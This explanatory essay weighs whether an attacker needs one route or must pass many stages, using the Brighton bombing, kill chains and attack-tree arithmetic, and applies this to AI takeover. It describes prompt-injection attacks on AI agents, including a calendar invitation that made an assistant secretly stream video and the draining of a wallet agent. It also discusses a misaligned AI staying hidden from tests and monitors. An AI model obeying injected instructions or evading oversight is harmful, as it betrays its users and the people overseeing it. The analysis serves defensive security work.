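# Does an attacker need only one route, or must it pass many stages? The security dispute and AI takeover

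## What does it mean to say that an attacker needs only one route?

The defender's dilemma is the security maxim that defenders must succeed every time, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Some security specialists reject it in favor of the reverse, the intruder's dilemma, in which an attacker must stay unnoticed throughout and the defender needs to notice only once.

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have the same dispute about whether AI systems could take power from humans against human wishes. Some think an AI would need just one workable plan among many. Others answer that any such plan would have to succeed at many steps while people could interrupt it. Both sides borrow the language of guards and burglars, but "succeeding once" can mean several things, so its meanings need to be separated first.

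### Where the maxim comes from

The most quoted wording of the maxim comes from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought a long armed campaign against British rule in Northern Ireland. At 2.54 am on 12 October 1984, an IRA time bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and most of her cabinet were staying for the Conservative Party conference. Five people died. Thatcher was unhurt, though the blast badly damaged the bathroom she had left about two minutes earlier.

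Nine hours later the IRA issued a statement from Dublin. *To Kill the Cabinet* (Wells, Palmer and colleagues, 1984), a souvenir issue of the Brighton *Evening Argus*, printed one of the earliest texts. After admitting to bad luck that day, the IRA warned the government: "we only have to be lucky once. You will have to be lucky always." Later versions vary a little in word order. Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, an article for the republican newspaper *An Phoblacht*, also prints a closing line that the souvenir leaves out: "Give Ireland peace and there will be no war." With that line restored, the warning reads as a threat tied to a demand. The IRA was bargaining, not proposing a theory of security.

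The police admitted that they could not have covered everything. Roger Birch, the chief constable of Sussex, conceded that the bombers had found a gap, according to *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* (Riddell, Brown and Wood, 1984) in the *Financial Times*. His force had planned mainly for a lobby by striking miners, and about 700 officers from all over Britain were ready for disorder in the streets. Staff searched bags at the conference centre but not at the hotel, which also had no metal detectors. Birch said it was impossible to search everyone who went in and out, since even a small amount of explosive can do great damage.

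A search at the hotel door that week would have come too late anyway. Patrick Magee, the IRA's bomb maker, had checked in under a false name in mid-September, hidden the device behind a bath panel on the sixth floor, set a timer for more than three weeks and gone home. When a police dog and its handler went through the hotel before Thatcher arrived, they searched rooms only on the first floor, where she would be staying.

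Computer security has its own version of this idea, the "defender's dilemma", a phrase that several authors seem to have reached independently. Its best-known use is as the title of a 2015 book, *The Defender's Dilemma*, that Martin Libicki, Lillian Ablon and Tim Webb wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. (The "security dilemma" in political science, in which one state's defensive measures look to its neighbour like preparations for attack, is a separate idea.) In *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser gives the form that practitioners usually repeat, that defenders must be right all the time but "the attacker needs to be right just once." On his account, the dilemma itself is the resulting choice of which paths to neglect, since defenders cannot watch them all equally well.

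The IRA counted attempts, since it could fail this year, come back next year, and go on until something worked. Zeltser's practitioners count paths, all open at once. Either way, the attacker wins if any one attempt or path succeeds. But having many paths doesn't guarantee more than one try, and an attacker with a single path might be able to try it a hundred times.

### The claim and its reverse

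The maxim rests on several assumptions, any of which can fail on its own. The target must have many ways in, and one of them must be enough. The defender must need to cover them all with limited guards, money or attention, so that guarding the back door better leaves the cellar less protected. The attacker must also be free to choose where and when to strike, preferably after seeing the defender's preparations. Magee had all these advantages at Brighton. He chose the hotel, the floor and the month, while the police prepared for a different attacker.

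David Bianco, a security specialist whom Zeltser quotes, points out that attackers usually know their target imperfectly, while its defenders can study it at leisure. Defenders can also reduce the number of ways in. Zeltser's example is single sign-on, which requires all of an organisation's staff to log in through one service to reach any of its online software. An intruder who wants any of those programs then has to get past that one well-guarded login.

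The larger problem with the maxim is that it counts an entire attack as being right "once", even though the attacker may have had to be right a dozen times along the way. For the defender, it counts blocking one path at one moment as a success.

The reverse claim is that an attacker must complete every step in that chain without being caught, so the defender needs to catch the attacker at only one step.

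Richard Bejtlich, writing about network intrusion detection, named this the intruder's dilemma in 2009, and Bianco proposed "the attacker's dilemma" for much the same idea in 2023. Its most familiar version is the seven-phase kill chain, a list of steps an intruder must complete in order. The argument has a weakness, though, because detecting an intruder doesn't always stop the attack. As Zeltser quotes him, Bejtlich says that a defender who detects one sign of the intruder can begin to respond, but the response may be slow or the intruder nearly done. Zeltser goes further and writes that interfering with one step foils the attack, then adds that the attacker must adjust tactics. An attacker who can adjust has lost time and perhaps surprise, but may still win.

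Brighton supports the reverse claim about as well as it supports the maxim. IRA members had scouted the party conferences of 1982 and 1983. Magee had to register at the hotel, receive the explosives from couriers, hide the bomb and trust that no plumber or guest would find it for over three weeks. In January 1984 police had dug up an IRA cache of six long-delay timers, numbered from one to seven with number four missing, so anyone who studied the numbers could have inferred that another timer was elsewhere. Two days after the explosion, the *Sunday Times* ran the headline "Intelligence warnings that were ignored" (*Brighton Bomb*, 1984). A headline from that week is weak evidence of what the police knew. Still, the defenders had several chances to stop the attack and used none of them in time.

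Magee's career shows what happens when they do. In 1983 an informer told the police about his plan to bomb a pub in Lancashire. Magee noticed that someone was following him and escaped to Dublin, free to try again. In June 1985 the police followed another IRA man to him, arrested both men and three others in a Glasgow flat, and found a list that led them to a bomb already planted in a London hotel.

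### Routes and stages in a burglary

To define the terms, suppose a burglar wants the silver in the dining room of a house with a front door, a back door, a cellar hatch and several windows.

A *route* is one complete way for an attacker to reach its goal. If a burglar's goal is to get away with the silver, one route runs through the back door to the dining room and out across the garden. Another begins at the cellar hatch and ends in a van on the street. People who talk about attackers needing "one way in" can easily forget that getting through a door is only the beginning of a route.

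A *stage* is a step that an attacker must complete to continue along a given route. On the back-door route, the burglar must force the lock, get past the dog, find the silver, and leave with it before a neighbour calls the police. Some stages, such as forcing the cellar hatch, belong to only one route, while others are part of every route. If the dog sleeps in the hall outside the dining room, every burglar has to pass it wherever he came in, so one alert dog helps protect against all the routes.

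An outcome is *disjunctive* if it happens when any one of several conditions is met. A house is open to burglars if the owner forgets to lock the front door, the back door or a single window. An outcome is *conjunctive* if it happens only when all of several conditions are met. A burglar gets away with the silver only if the lock gives, the dog stays quiet, the silver is where he expects it, and no neighbour looks out. Most real attacks are disjunctive across routes and conjunctive along each route, so it is too simple to ask whether attacks in general are one or the other.

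*AI takeover* means AI systems gaining power over humanity that humans did not grant and cannot take back. It is like a house-sitter changing the locks and transferring the deeds to his own name while the owners are abroad. Lending him the keys was not a takeover, because the owners chose to do it and could ask for them back.

The philosopher Adam Bales, as summarised by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), distinguished three ways in which humans could lose power. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in settling humanity's future. Domination is the most like the burglar's attack. Disenfranchisement might come about without any hostile act, and it counts as takeover only if humans neither gave AI systems that role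 nor could revoke it.

Chin and colleagues prefer to start from what it means to be in control, which they define as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts the things they depend on, even if no AI gains any power. They also discuss work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, in which the economy, culture and the state slowly stop responding to human preferences. The terms "routes" and "stages" fit such cases poorly because they imply an attacker who has a goal and could be caught, and these cases have no attacker.

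### Stages of an attack and premises of an argument

Arguments that AI is dangerous often consist of a list of claims: people will build very capable AI systems; some of those systems will be misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from the ones their developers intended; the misaligned systems will seek power; and they will get it. The list is conjunctive, meaning that every claim must hold for the conclusion to follow. It looks like the list of things the burglar has to do, and this resemblance misleads people on both sides of the debate.

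A stage of an attack is something the attacker does at a particular time, and it may leave a trace, such as broken glass, a dog's bark, or an odd entry in a computer's log. A premise of an argument is something that has to be true for the argument to hold. "This man wants the silver" is a premise of any prediction that he will break in tonight, but no alarm rings when it becomes true. Similarly, the premise "The AI is misaligned" could be true for months while the system did its work well and showed its developers nothing unusual.

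If each of the four premises above has an even chance of being true, given the earlier ones, the conclusion has a probability of about 6%. That figure may be reasonable, but it contains almost no information about defence, because most of the doubt concerns whether an attack would ever begin. Routes and stages matter only to the last premise, that the AI systems will get the power they seek. Splitting the second premise into three would give nobody another chance to intervene, and splitting an attack into finer stages does so only if somebody is watching at the added points.

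Developers can sometimes turn a premise into an opportunity to stop the AI. If they test a model for misalignment before releasing it, and the test works, they can hold a misaligned model back. That opportunity depends on how well the test works. Anyone who lists "the AI is misaligned" among the hurdles an AI must clear is implicitly assuming such a test.

### What the choice of picture changes

Someone who thinks of a takeover as having many possible routes will find it more likely with each added route, even if each plan looks poor, while someone who thinks of it as a long sequence of stages will find it less likely with each added stage. The two can agree about every fact of a proposed scenario and still leave with opposite impressions, depending on whether they spent the conversation thinking of new routes or of new things that could go wrong for the attacker.

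The two pictures also imply different spending. If any open entrance is fatal, the money should go on closing entrances by repairing software flaws, cutting connections, and limiting what an AI system may touch. If every attacker has to pass many points unseen, more of it should go on detection, which means logs, monitors, and people with the authority to shut something down when they see it. William Lynn, as US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "a fortress mentality will not work" in a setting that favours offence. Zeltser, who thinks the defender's dilemma is wrong, still tells defenders to switch off unneeded services and patch the rest, so he recommends closing entrances as well as detecting intruders.

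With AI, it is harder to decide how to divide money between closing entrances and detecting attacks. Closing entrances helps little if nobody can list the ones a very capable system might find, and detection is not much use if the system acts faster than its overseers can read, or in ways they cannot interpret.

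## How does a kill chain turn one attack into many chances to stop it?

Computer security borrowed the phrase "kill chain" from the military, where it first described the attacker's own job. US targeting doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find a suitable target, fix its location, track it, target it with a suitable weapon, engage it, and assess the effect. The US Air Force used the list to look for gaps in its own reconnaissance, because a failure at any one step interrupts the whole process. The list is just as useful to defenders. SecurityWeek quotes Dan Flatley, a retired Marine major who flew the F-35 stealth fighter, as saying that his side doesn't try to prevent every part of an enemy's chain, "just snap one of those links."

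In 2011 Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, three employees of the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, applied the idea to computer intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. They were worried about well-funded groups that spend years trying to steal military or commercial secrets, and that virus scanners and software updates do not keep out. Companies at the time mostly began their response after a break-in, which the three thought guaranteed that defenders would be too late. They listed seven phases that an intruder must complete, several of them before the break-in, and asked what a defender could do at each.

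### One phishing email, seven phases

Their case study begins with a phishing email, one that tries to trick its reader into opening something harmful. It reached Lockheed Martin on 3 March 2009. In the first phase, *reconnaissance*, the attackers had picked five recipients, all of whom had received similar emails before, and copied a genuine nomination form from the website of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a professional society. In the second, *weaponization*, they built a file that held the harmless form, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and an encrypted installer for a backdoor, a program that gives an outsider secret access to a computer. *Delivery* was the email itself, sent from a Yahoo account in the name of a real AIAA employee.

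The company's analysts spotted the suspicious attachment, and the attack never reached its goal. They took the file apart and worked out what the later stages would have done. Opening it would have started *exploitation* through a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that Adobe had disclosed on 19 February and did not patch until 10 March, so a computer with every available update was still vulnerable. While the recipient looked at the harmless form, *installation* would have placed the backdoor in the Internet Explorer folder, under names that looked normal there. For *command and control*, the backdoor would have contacted an outside server with what looked like ordinary web traffic, which would have let an intruder operate the computer by hand. Only then could the intruders have taken *actions on objectives*, which usually means copying data out.

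For each phase, Hutchins and colleagues listed ways to detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy, six verbs from US military doctrine on information operations. For example, a software patch denies exploitation, while a protection that stops data from running as code disrupts it once it has begun.

| Phase | Detect | Deny | Disrupt, degrade or deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Analysis of website visits | Firewall rules | – |
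| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention | – |
| Delivery | An alert user | Web filter | Virus scanning in transit; a queue that delays messages |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the computer | Patches | Protection that stops data from running as code |
| Installation | Intrusion detection on the computer | Confining programs to a closed-off area | Antivirus software |
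| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall rules | Intrusion prevention; slowing the connection; redirecting it |
| Actions on objectives | Audit logs | – | Limits on network capacity; decoy systems |

They had nothing to enter under "destroy" for any phase.

Some of the seven rows give defenders a better chance to stop an attack than others. Cloppert, who described an earlier, six-stage version of the chain in *Security Intelligence*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, conceded that reconnaissance often looks the same as normal activity, since the intruder may only be browsing a public website. Weaponization happens on the attacker's own machine, so defenders can recognise the packaging only at delivery. Some intrusions also skip phases. According to Dark Reading's *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, the exploitation step is relevant only when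 the attacker uses an exploit, and an intruder who logs in with a stolen password does not need one. Others have redrawn the chain, including Pols, who proposed a "unified" version in his Leiden University thesis, *Modeling Fancy Bear Cyber Attacks*. The number of stages in an attack therefore depends partly on which version of the chain is used.

### Which defence held each time

Hutchins and colleagues also sketch a campaign of three attempts over seven months to show how defences should change between attempts. In December the defenders detect the weaponized file and block its delivery. When they examine it, they find a zero-day exploit, one for a flaw they did not know about. They had no defence against the exploit, so only the block at delivery stopped the attack.

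In March the attackers return with new packaging and new delivery infrastructure, and get past both of the defences that worked in December. But they use the same exploit, and the attempt fails. It must have been stopped after delivery, most likely at exploitation, where the defenders knew what to expect from their December analysis. By June the defenders have detection and blocks in layers from weaponization to command and control, so a file that got past one layer would face another.

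The real attackers in 2009 moved faster. On 4 March, a day after the AIAA email, they used the same Yahoo account to send an email about a missile defence conference. They changed the recipients, the subject and the internet address from which they connected to Yahoo, but reused the sender, the encryption key, the exploit and the backdoor installer. The defenders used these repeated features to block the email.

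The third email came on 23 March from a new sender, to new recipients, with a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw Microsoft did not acknowledge for another ten days or patch until 12 May. No patch or virus signature for that flaw could have helped. The defenders stopped the email at delivery because the attackers had connected to Yahoo from the same internet address as on 4 March, the only delivery detail the second and third emails shared. If the attackers had changed that address too, they would still have been using the same encryption method, backdoor and server as before, so the defenders would have had further chances to recognise them.

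This is good evidence that the method can work against a capable attacker, but weak evidence of how often it does, because it comes from a company describing its own successes, and its case studies cannot include intrusions it never noticed.

### Two claims in one paper

Hutchins and colleagues make two claims about these cases that are easy to confuse. The first is that an intruder must complete every phase of an attempt, so blocking any one phase stops that attempt. This would be true even if the defenders learned nothing from the block and the attackers returned the next morning, as they did in March 2009.

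The other claim is that defenders can learn from repeated attempts. Intruders who want to save money and effort reuse tools, servers and habits, which defenders can learn to recognise. This is why the analysts in March 2009 dissected emails that had already failed. If a filter silently discards a malicious email, the attempt is stopped, but the defenders learn nothing about the backdoor inside, which may arrive another way next time.

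The three conclude from these claims that such attackers have "no inherent advantage over defenders", and the conclusion depends on both. If defenders could only block individual attempts, a patient attacker could keep trying until one worked, as the IRA threatened to do after Brighton. If defenders could only learn from what attackers reuse, they might learn a great deal while the thefts kept succeeding. Even together, the claims support the conclusion only if defenders adapt faster than attackers do, a condition Hutchins and colleagues state themselves. They also assume that attackers must reuse things for an intrusion to be economical, and they leave the modelling of attackers' costs to later research. The second claim would not apply to an attacker who could cheaply replace everything after each failure.

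### Noticing once

Richard Bejtlich had made the defender's case two years earlier, after a long disagreement on a security mailing list. In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, a post on his TaoSecurity blog, he accepted much of the maxim. He wrote that an intruder needs to exploit only one of many machines, and that in most organisations the rest are soon compromised too.

Bejtlich built on the idea that one sign of an intruder is enough to start a response. He added that one compromised computer already offers several kinds of evidence, and that the chance of somebody noticing rises as the intruder spreads to others. An intruder who wants control of the whole company can hardly avoid this exposure, though one who wants a single file from a single laptop may never face it.

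Bejtlich cautioned that this depends on visibility, meaning how much of the network the defenders can observe. The security team often doesn't control this, because other departments own the computers. If nobody collects records from any of them, the hundredth compromised machine is no easier to notice than the first. He offered the intruder's dilemma partly as an argument security teams could use to ask for better visibility.

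Bianco was already using the name "attacker's dilemma" in December 2021. Bianco (2021), in *Five Lies and a Truth*, a talk for security staff, complained that the maxim looks only at the point of entry, and he traced it to five false assumptions:

- Defence and offence are separate activities. Bianco answered that a defender who quickly blocks a tool or address forces the attacker to spend effort replacing it.
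- Defenders must be on duty around the clock. He called this "kind of true", but thought automation could remove the worst of the disadvantage.
- Defenders have to play fair. They can in fact lie to intruders as much as they like, with decoys for example.
- Nobody can defend against zero-day exploits. An exploit gives the intruder only a foothold, and defenders can watch for what the intruder does next.
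- Defenders must be right every time. An attack takes place over time, and they can detect it at any point.

The answer on zero-day exploits fits the 23 March email well, since almost everything behind its new exploit was old. Bianco's answer on round-the-clock duty is less convincing. He noted that defenders can train and improve their systems between attacks, but on his slide the attackers use the same time to plan the next one. He also argued that belief in the maxim demoralises defenders and leads to bad spending, which is plausible, though he gives no data for it in his slides.

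### The attacker who changes one link

Blocking an attacker's email doesn't end the attack the way breaking a link ruins a chain. He still knows whom to target, and his backdoor and server are ready, so he can write from another address or switch to another method. Lockheed Martin's own team found that intruders between 2004 and 2010 mostly delivered their files through email attachments, websites and USB sticks, so blocking one of these routes leaves the others open.

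This is a serious objection to the first claim. In the invented December-to-March campaign, for example, the attackers changed two phases and got past the defences at both. How much the objection matters depends on how hard such changes are to make. In the SANS article, Cloppert observed that an attacker can change a forged sender's address "on a whim", while finding another mail server that will relay messages for strangers takes more effort, though still not a great deal. Blocking only the address therefore gains a defender very little time, whereas recognising the backdoor, or the intruder's way of working inside the network, forces the attacker to do much more work.

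A former colleague of Bianco's, who writes detection rules for companies, argues in Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth* that it is impractical for attackers to make every step new. Even Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used only four zero-day exploits. He adds that running code on a victim's computer is rarely the end of an attack, though he admits exceptions such as malware that steals passwords the moment it runs. The maxim is closest to the truth in those cases, because the attack is over before anyone can respond.

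Hutchins and colleagues want defenders to detect attacks earlier in the chain, since a block before the break-in prevents all the damage. But the early phases are also the easiest for an attacker to change. An intruder who came for data has to get it out of the network whichever way he came in. A block at the exit therefore covers many routes, though it is also the last chance to stop him. The combined value of an early and a late block depends on how many routes pass through each and whether they fail together.

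### A chain that begins inside

Attacks on AI agents have pushed some security researchers towards the later phases. An AI agent here is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reads material and acts on it with tools such as email or a web browser. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a shared document, and the model follows them. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, call malicious prompts of this kind "promptware" and divide such attacks into seven stages:

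1. Initial access, the prompt injection itself.
2. Privilege escalation, in which the attacker gets the model to ignore its safety training (a "jailbreak").
3. Reconnaissance, in which the injected prompt makes the model reveal which files, tools and accounts it can reach.
4. Persistence, in which the instructions survive in the agent's memory or in documents it will read again.
5. Command and control, in which the agent fetches new instructions from the attacker over the internet.
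6. Lateral movement to other programs, devices or users.
7. Actions on objective, such as stealing data or money.

Lockheed Martin's chain starts with reconnaissance by the attacker. In Brodt and colleagues' chain, reconnaissance happens after entry, through the injected prompt, because the attacker may not know in advance what kind of program will read it. Brodt and colleagues also say that attackers may skip, merge or reorder stages. Reconnaissance is optional if the attacker already knows the target, and command and control is also optional.

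The bigger change is in what they expect of the defence. A language model receives its owner's commands, a user's email and a stranger's web page as one stream of text, with no reliable way to tell instructions from content. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a shorter essay by the same four researchers, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can fix prompt injection in current models. Hutchins and colleagues wanted to stop the email from arriving, but Schneier and colleagues think defenders should assume that the first stage will succeed and try to break the chain afterwards.

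One of their examples is a demonstration against Google's Assistant. The researchers put malicious instructions in the title of a calendar invitation, written so that the assistant would act on them later. The instructions stayed in the victim's calendar, and when the victim asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant opened Zoom and secretly streamed video of the victim. That attack completed five of the seven stages. If the assistant had lacked permission to open other programs, it could not have started the stream, even after reading the invitation.

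Brodt and colleagues examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 went beyond three stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 completed four or five. Their table lists 22 attacks that completed at least four stages, though their abstract gives the count as "at least twenty-one". No attack completed more than five, but this isn't evidence that defenders stopped them, since two of the stages are optional. The rise is also hard to interpret, because many of the entries are demonstrations by security researchers, who chose what to show, and because companies gave these programs more tools and permissions to abuse over the same years.

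A short chain can also do harm. In November 2024 someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000. The attack had only three stages, and it succeeded on the 482nd attempt.

Defenders do not yet have many measures for most of the later stages. Brodt and colleagues found that researchers had concentrated on keeping injections out and resisting jailbreaks. They counted three kinds of defence against command and control, three against lateral movement, seven against the final actions and none against reconnaissance. The measures that prevent an attack outright, rather than making it less likely, all made the agent markedly less useful. For instance, running an agent's actions in a sealed environment keeps it away from the user's files and accounts whether or not it has been hijacked.

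## What does the arithmetic say when an attack has both routes and stages?

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier put routes and stages on one diagram in *Attack Trees* (1999), twelve years before Lockheed Martin's team published its kill chain. He wrote the attacker's goal at the top, with the ways of reaching it branching downwards. To open a safe, for example, an attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or have it installed badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so Schneier joined them with OR. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the attacker must both listen to the owner and get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so he joined those steps with AND.

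Each point on the tree can then have a value, such as a cost. An OR point costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND point costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe costs $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes hiring thugs to threaten him, which costs $60,000. Raising his pay further would not make the safe more expensive to open.

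Schneier saw the same mistake in arguments about PGP, an email encryption program. Its users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but an attacker could far more easily record what they typed, so longer keys only protected a route that no sensible attacker would choose.

A tree contains only attacks somebody has thought of. Schneier advised passing it around for other people to add to, perhaps for months, and admitted that something might still be missing. A missing OR branch makes the system look safer than it is, while a missing AND step makes it look weaker.

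### Ten routes of seven stages

Schneier mentioned probability as another value to put on the tree, though he worked his example through with costs. Suppose a route has *n* stages, and at each one the defenders stop the attacker with probability *d*, whatever happened at the others. The attacker gets past one stage with probability 1 − d and completes the whole route with probability

p = (1 − d)ⁿ

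Now suppose the attacker tries *k* such routes, which succeed or fail independently of each other. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ = 1 − (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)ᵏ

Suppose an attack must pass seven stages, the number in Lockheed Martin's chain, and defenders stop the attacker 30% of the time at each. Even with defenses this weak, only about 8% of attacks get through the whole route (0.7^7 ≈ 0.082). If the attacker has ten such routes and tries them all, the chance that at least one works is about 58%. With eight routes, it is just under 50%.

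The result depends heavily on how good the defenders are at each stage.

| Chance of stopping the attacker at each of seven stages | One route | Ten routes | A hundred routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 30% | 8% | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 7.5% | 54% |
| 70% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

The defender's dilemma describes the top right of this table well, and the intruder's dilemma describes the bottom left. Someone who knows only that an attack has seven stages, or only that it has a hundred routes, can't tell which part of the table applies.

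An attacker can also make up for extra stages by finding more routes. If each stage has a 30% chance of stopping him, adding an eighth stage to every route cuts each route's chance of success by three tenths, and he needs about 43% more routes to compensate. Fourteen routes of eight stages give him a 56% chance of success, almost the same as ten routes of seven. To cancel a tenfold increase in routes, the defenders would have to add six or seven stages to every route.

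The formula assumes that the attacker tries every route, which is doubtful if a failed attempt alerts the defenders. An attacker with time for only one route will pick the best, and his chance of success is then the chance on that route. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from an industry body, gives the example of a company that keeps valuable data in the cloud. To attack the database directly, an intruder must beat a patched flaw, a divided network and encryption, with chances of success of 0.01%, 1% and 0.01%. Multiplied together, these come to one in ten billion, though the paper gives one in a billion, an error that doesn't affect its conclusion. The intruder could instead send a phishing email to a developer and use the passwords stored on the developer's computer, which has a 0.045% chance of working. He will choose the developer, so more encryption on the database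 would not make the company safer. The paper warns that its numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

### One fault behind every stage

In the table, each stage gets its own fair chance to stop the attacker. Real defences often depend on the same things, and a fault in one of those things is a *common-cause failure*, one that makes several defences fail together. Suppose the alarms at all seven stages report to a single monitoring system, which is down 5% of the time. When it is down, the attacker always gets through, and when it is up, he has his old 8% chance. His overall chance on one route is

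0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.082 = 0.128

or about 13%. A fault that is absent nineteen days out of twenty has raised his odds by more than half.

Adding stages doesn't help much when they share a monitoring system. If the defences were independent, going from seven stages to twenty would cut the attacker's chance from 8% to under 0.1%. With the shared system, it falls only from 13% to 5.1%, and adding more stages can't bring it below 5%. The money would be better spent on a second monitoring system.

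With ten routes, the effect of the fault depends on how many routes it affects at once. A failure that stops monitoring on all ten together raises the attacker's chance only from 58% to 60%, since he was already likely to get in. If each route has its own monitoring system, each down 5% of the time at different moments, his chance rises to 75%, because an attacker who tries all ten is fairly likely to find one unwatched.

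The Cloud Security Alliance paper names two realistic common causes: one unknown software flaw that defeats several layers, and stolen administrator passwords that let an intruder switch several off. It still concludes that the multiplication "mostly holds", which is too generous. In its own example, three layers that each let through 10% of attackers together let through 0.1%. A 1% chance of a fault that opens all three raises that figure to 1.1%, eleven times as high.

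### Routes that pass the same point

Shared stages can also help the defender. In the burglary example, every route led past a dog in the hall. Suppose each of the ten routes has six separate stages before it reaches the dog, which on any given night is either awake and stops everybody, or asleep and stops nobody. The burglar has about a 71% chance of getting through the six separate stages on at least one route. If the dog is awake 30% of the time, he gets the silver 50% of the time, compared with 58% when the routes shared no stages.

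A better dog makes far more difference. If it is awake 90% of the time, the burglar's chance falls to 7%. Without a shared stage like the dog, the owner would have to make one stage on each of the ten routes just as reliable, and would still face an 11% chance of losing the silver. The shared stage also sets a ceiling, because the burglar can succeed only when the dog is asleep. Even a thousand routes to the hall would not raise the chance above 10%.

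But anyone who drugs the dog opens all ten routes at once. The Cloud Security Alliance paper notes that stolen credentials can serve an intruder on many routes, while a second proof of identity at login, or a filter on data leaving the network, obstructs many routes. It most strongly recommends removing routes altogether by dividing a network into zones that cannot reach each other. In the ten-route example, removing five routes cuts the attacker's chance of success from 58% to 35%. The paper adds that removed routes tend to come back through forgotten exceptions, so somebody has to keep checking that they are gone.

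### Paddy needs one bug

The maxim looks strongest for software flaws, because a program may contain an enormous number of them. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a product like Windows 2000 with a million bugs, each of which would turn up on average once in a billion hours of testing. In his example, Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job and can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, whose job is to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs to help him and ten million hours of testing a year.

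In Anderson's example, after a year Paddy has found one bug and Brian has found 100,000, but there is only a 10% chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug. After ten years Brian will have found it, but by then Paddy will have found nine more.

Anderson's figures for Paddy are right, but his figures for Brian are off by a factor of ten, which makes his case look weaker than it is. If there are a million bugs and each takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find, testers will find about one bug per thousand hours. Brian tests for ten million hours a year, so in the first year he finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, and has a 1% chance of finding Paddy's. After ten years his chance is about 10%, and he would need about seventy years for an even chance.

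He considered three ways out for Brian:

- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs a hundred volunteers to find one a year, and together they still do only a hundredth of Brian's testing.
- One fix might remove many bugs, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into a working program) eliminates a whole type of error. But if that got rid of half of them, Paddy would merely wait two years for his bug instead of one.
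- The part of the system that security depends on could be small enough for testers to find all its bugs. If only 1,000 of the million bugs were of any use to Paddy, he would expect to find one every thousand years.

The last would solve the problem, but Anderson doubted it would happen soon. Operating system vendors succeed by making work easy for developers who write programs for their systems, and a small, strict core makes that work harder.

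Paddy's attack also has only one stage. *The worst truism in information security*, a blog post, objects to this way of thinking because a measure such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off area, can force an attacker to chain several bugs together. With Anderson's figures corrected, Paddy would take about seven years to assemble an attack that needed seven bugs. By the end of the tenth year, Brian would have an even chance of having found at least one of the seven, though only a 10% chance of having found any particular one.

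### When AI finds the bugs

The Cloud Security Alliance paper replaces Anderson's two testers with two rates. If attackers and defenders each discover hidden bugs at some steady rate, the share that attackers discover first is roughly

attackers' rate ÷ (attackers' rate + defenders' rate)

Paddy has about a one in 10,000 chance of finding any given bug before Brian does. Since there are a million bugs, he can expect to find about a hundred of them first over the life of the software.

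Suppose AI made both men a thousand times faster. Paddy would still find about a hundred bugs before Brian did, but Brian would work so quickly that only about 45 of the million bugs would remain after a year. If only Paddy had the AI, he would find about 91,000 bugs first. The number Paddy finds first therefore depends on whether AI speeds up one side more than the other, while speeding up both equally means the software is nearly clean sooner.

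That favourable outcome assumes that somebody fixes every bug as soon as it is found and that nobody writes new ones. In the paper's model, the number of usable flaws settles at the arrival rate of new flaws divided by the rate at which defenders fix them, so it never reaches zero. The paper estimates that attackers start to exploit a newly disclosed flaw within a week, while companies take around sixty days on average to deploy the fix in their own data centres.

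The evidence from 2026 fits this picture. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 security flaws in Firefox and that Mozilla had fixed all of them in a single release. The paper reports that defenders across the wider group of organisations in the same project patched fewer than 1% of the flaws found during the initial period. Nobody has said how many of those flaws an attacker could have exploited, so the figure may exaggerate the danger. Mozilla writes its own code and releases new versions often. By contrast, a company that runs twenty-year-old accounting software cannot fix it however many bugs an AI finds, and volunteers who maintain free software can fix theirs but may not have time.

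The paper predicts that AI will favour attackers for now and defenders later, once developers use it to remove flaws before release. It acknowledges that its variables cannot be measured, so this prediction is a judgement about which way the rates will move.

### Defenders who must divide a budget

So far, *d* has been a fixed number. In practice it depends on how much each side spends and where, and each side takes the other's spending into account. Clark and Konrad's *Asymmetric Conflict* (2007) models these decisions as a contest on several fronts, where the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. Economists call the defender's position a "weakest link" problem and the attacker's a "best shot" problem.

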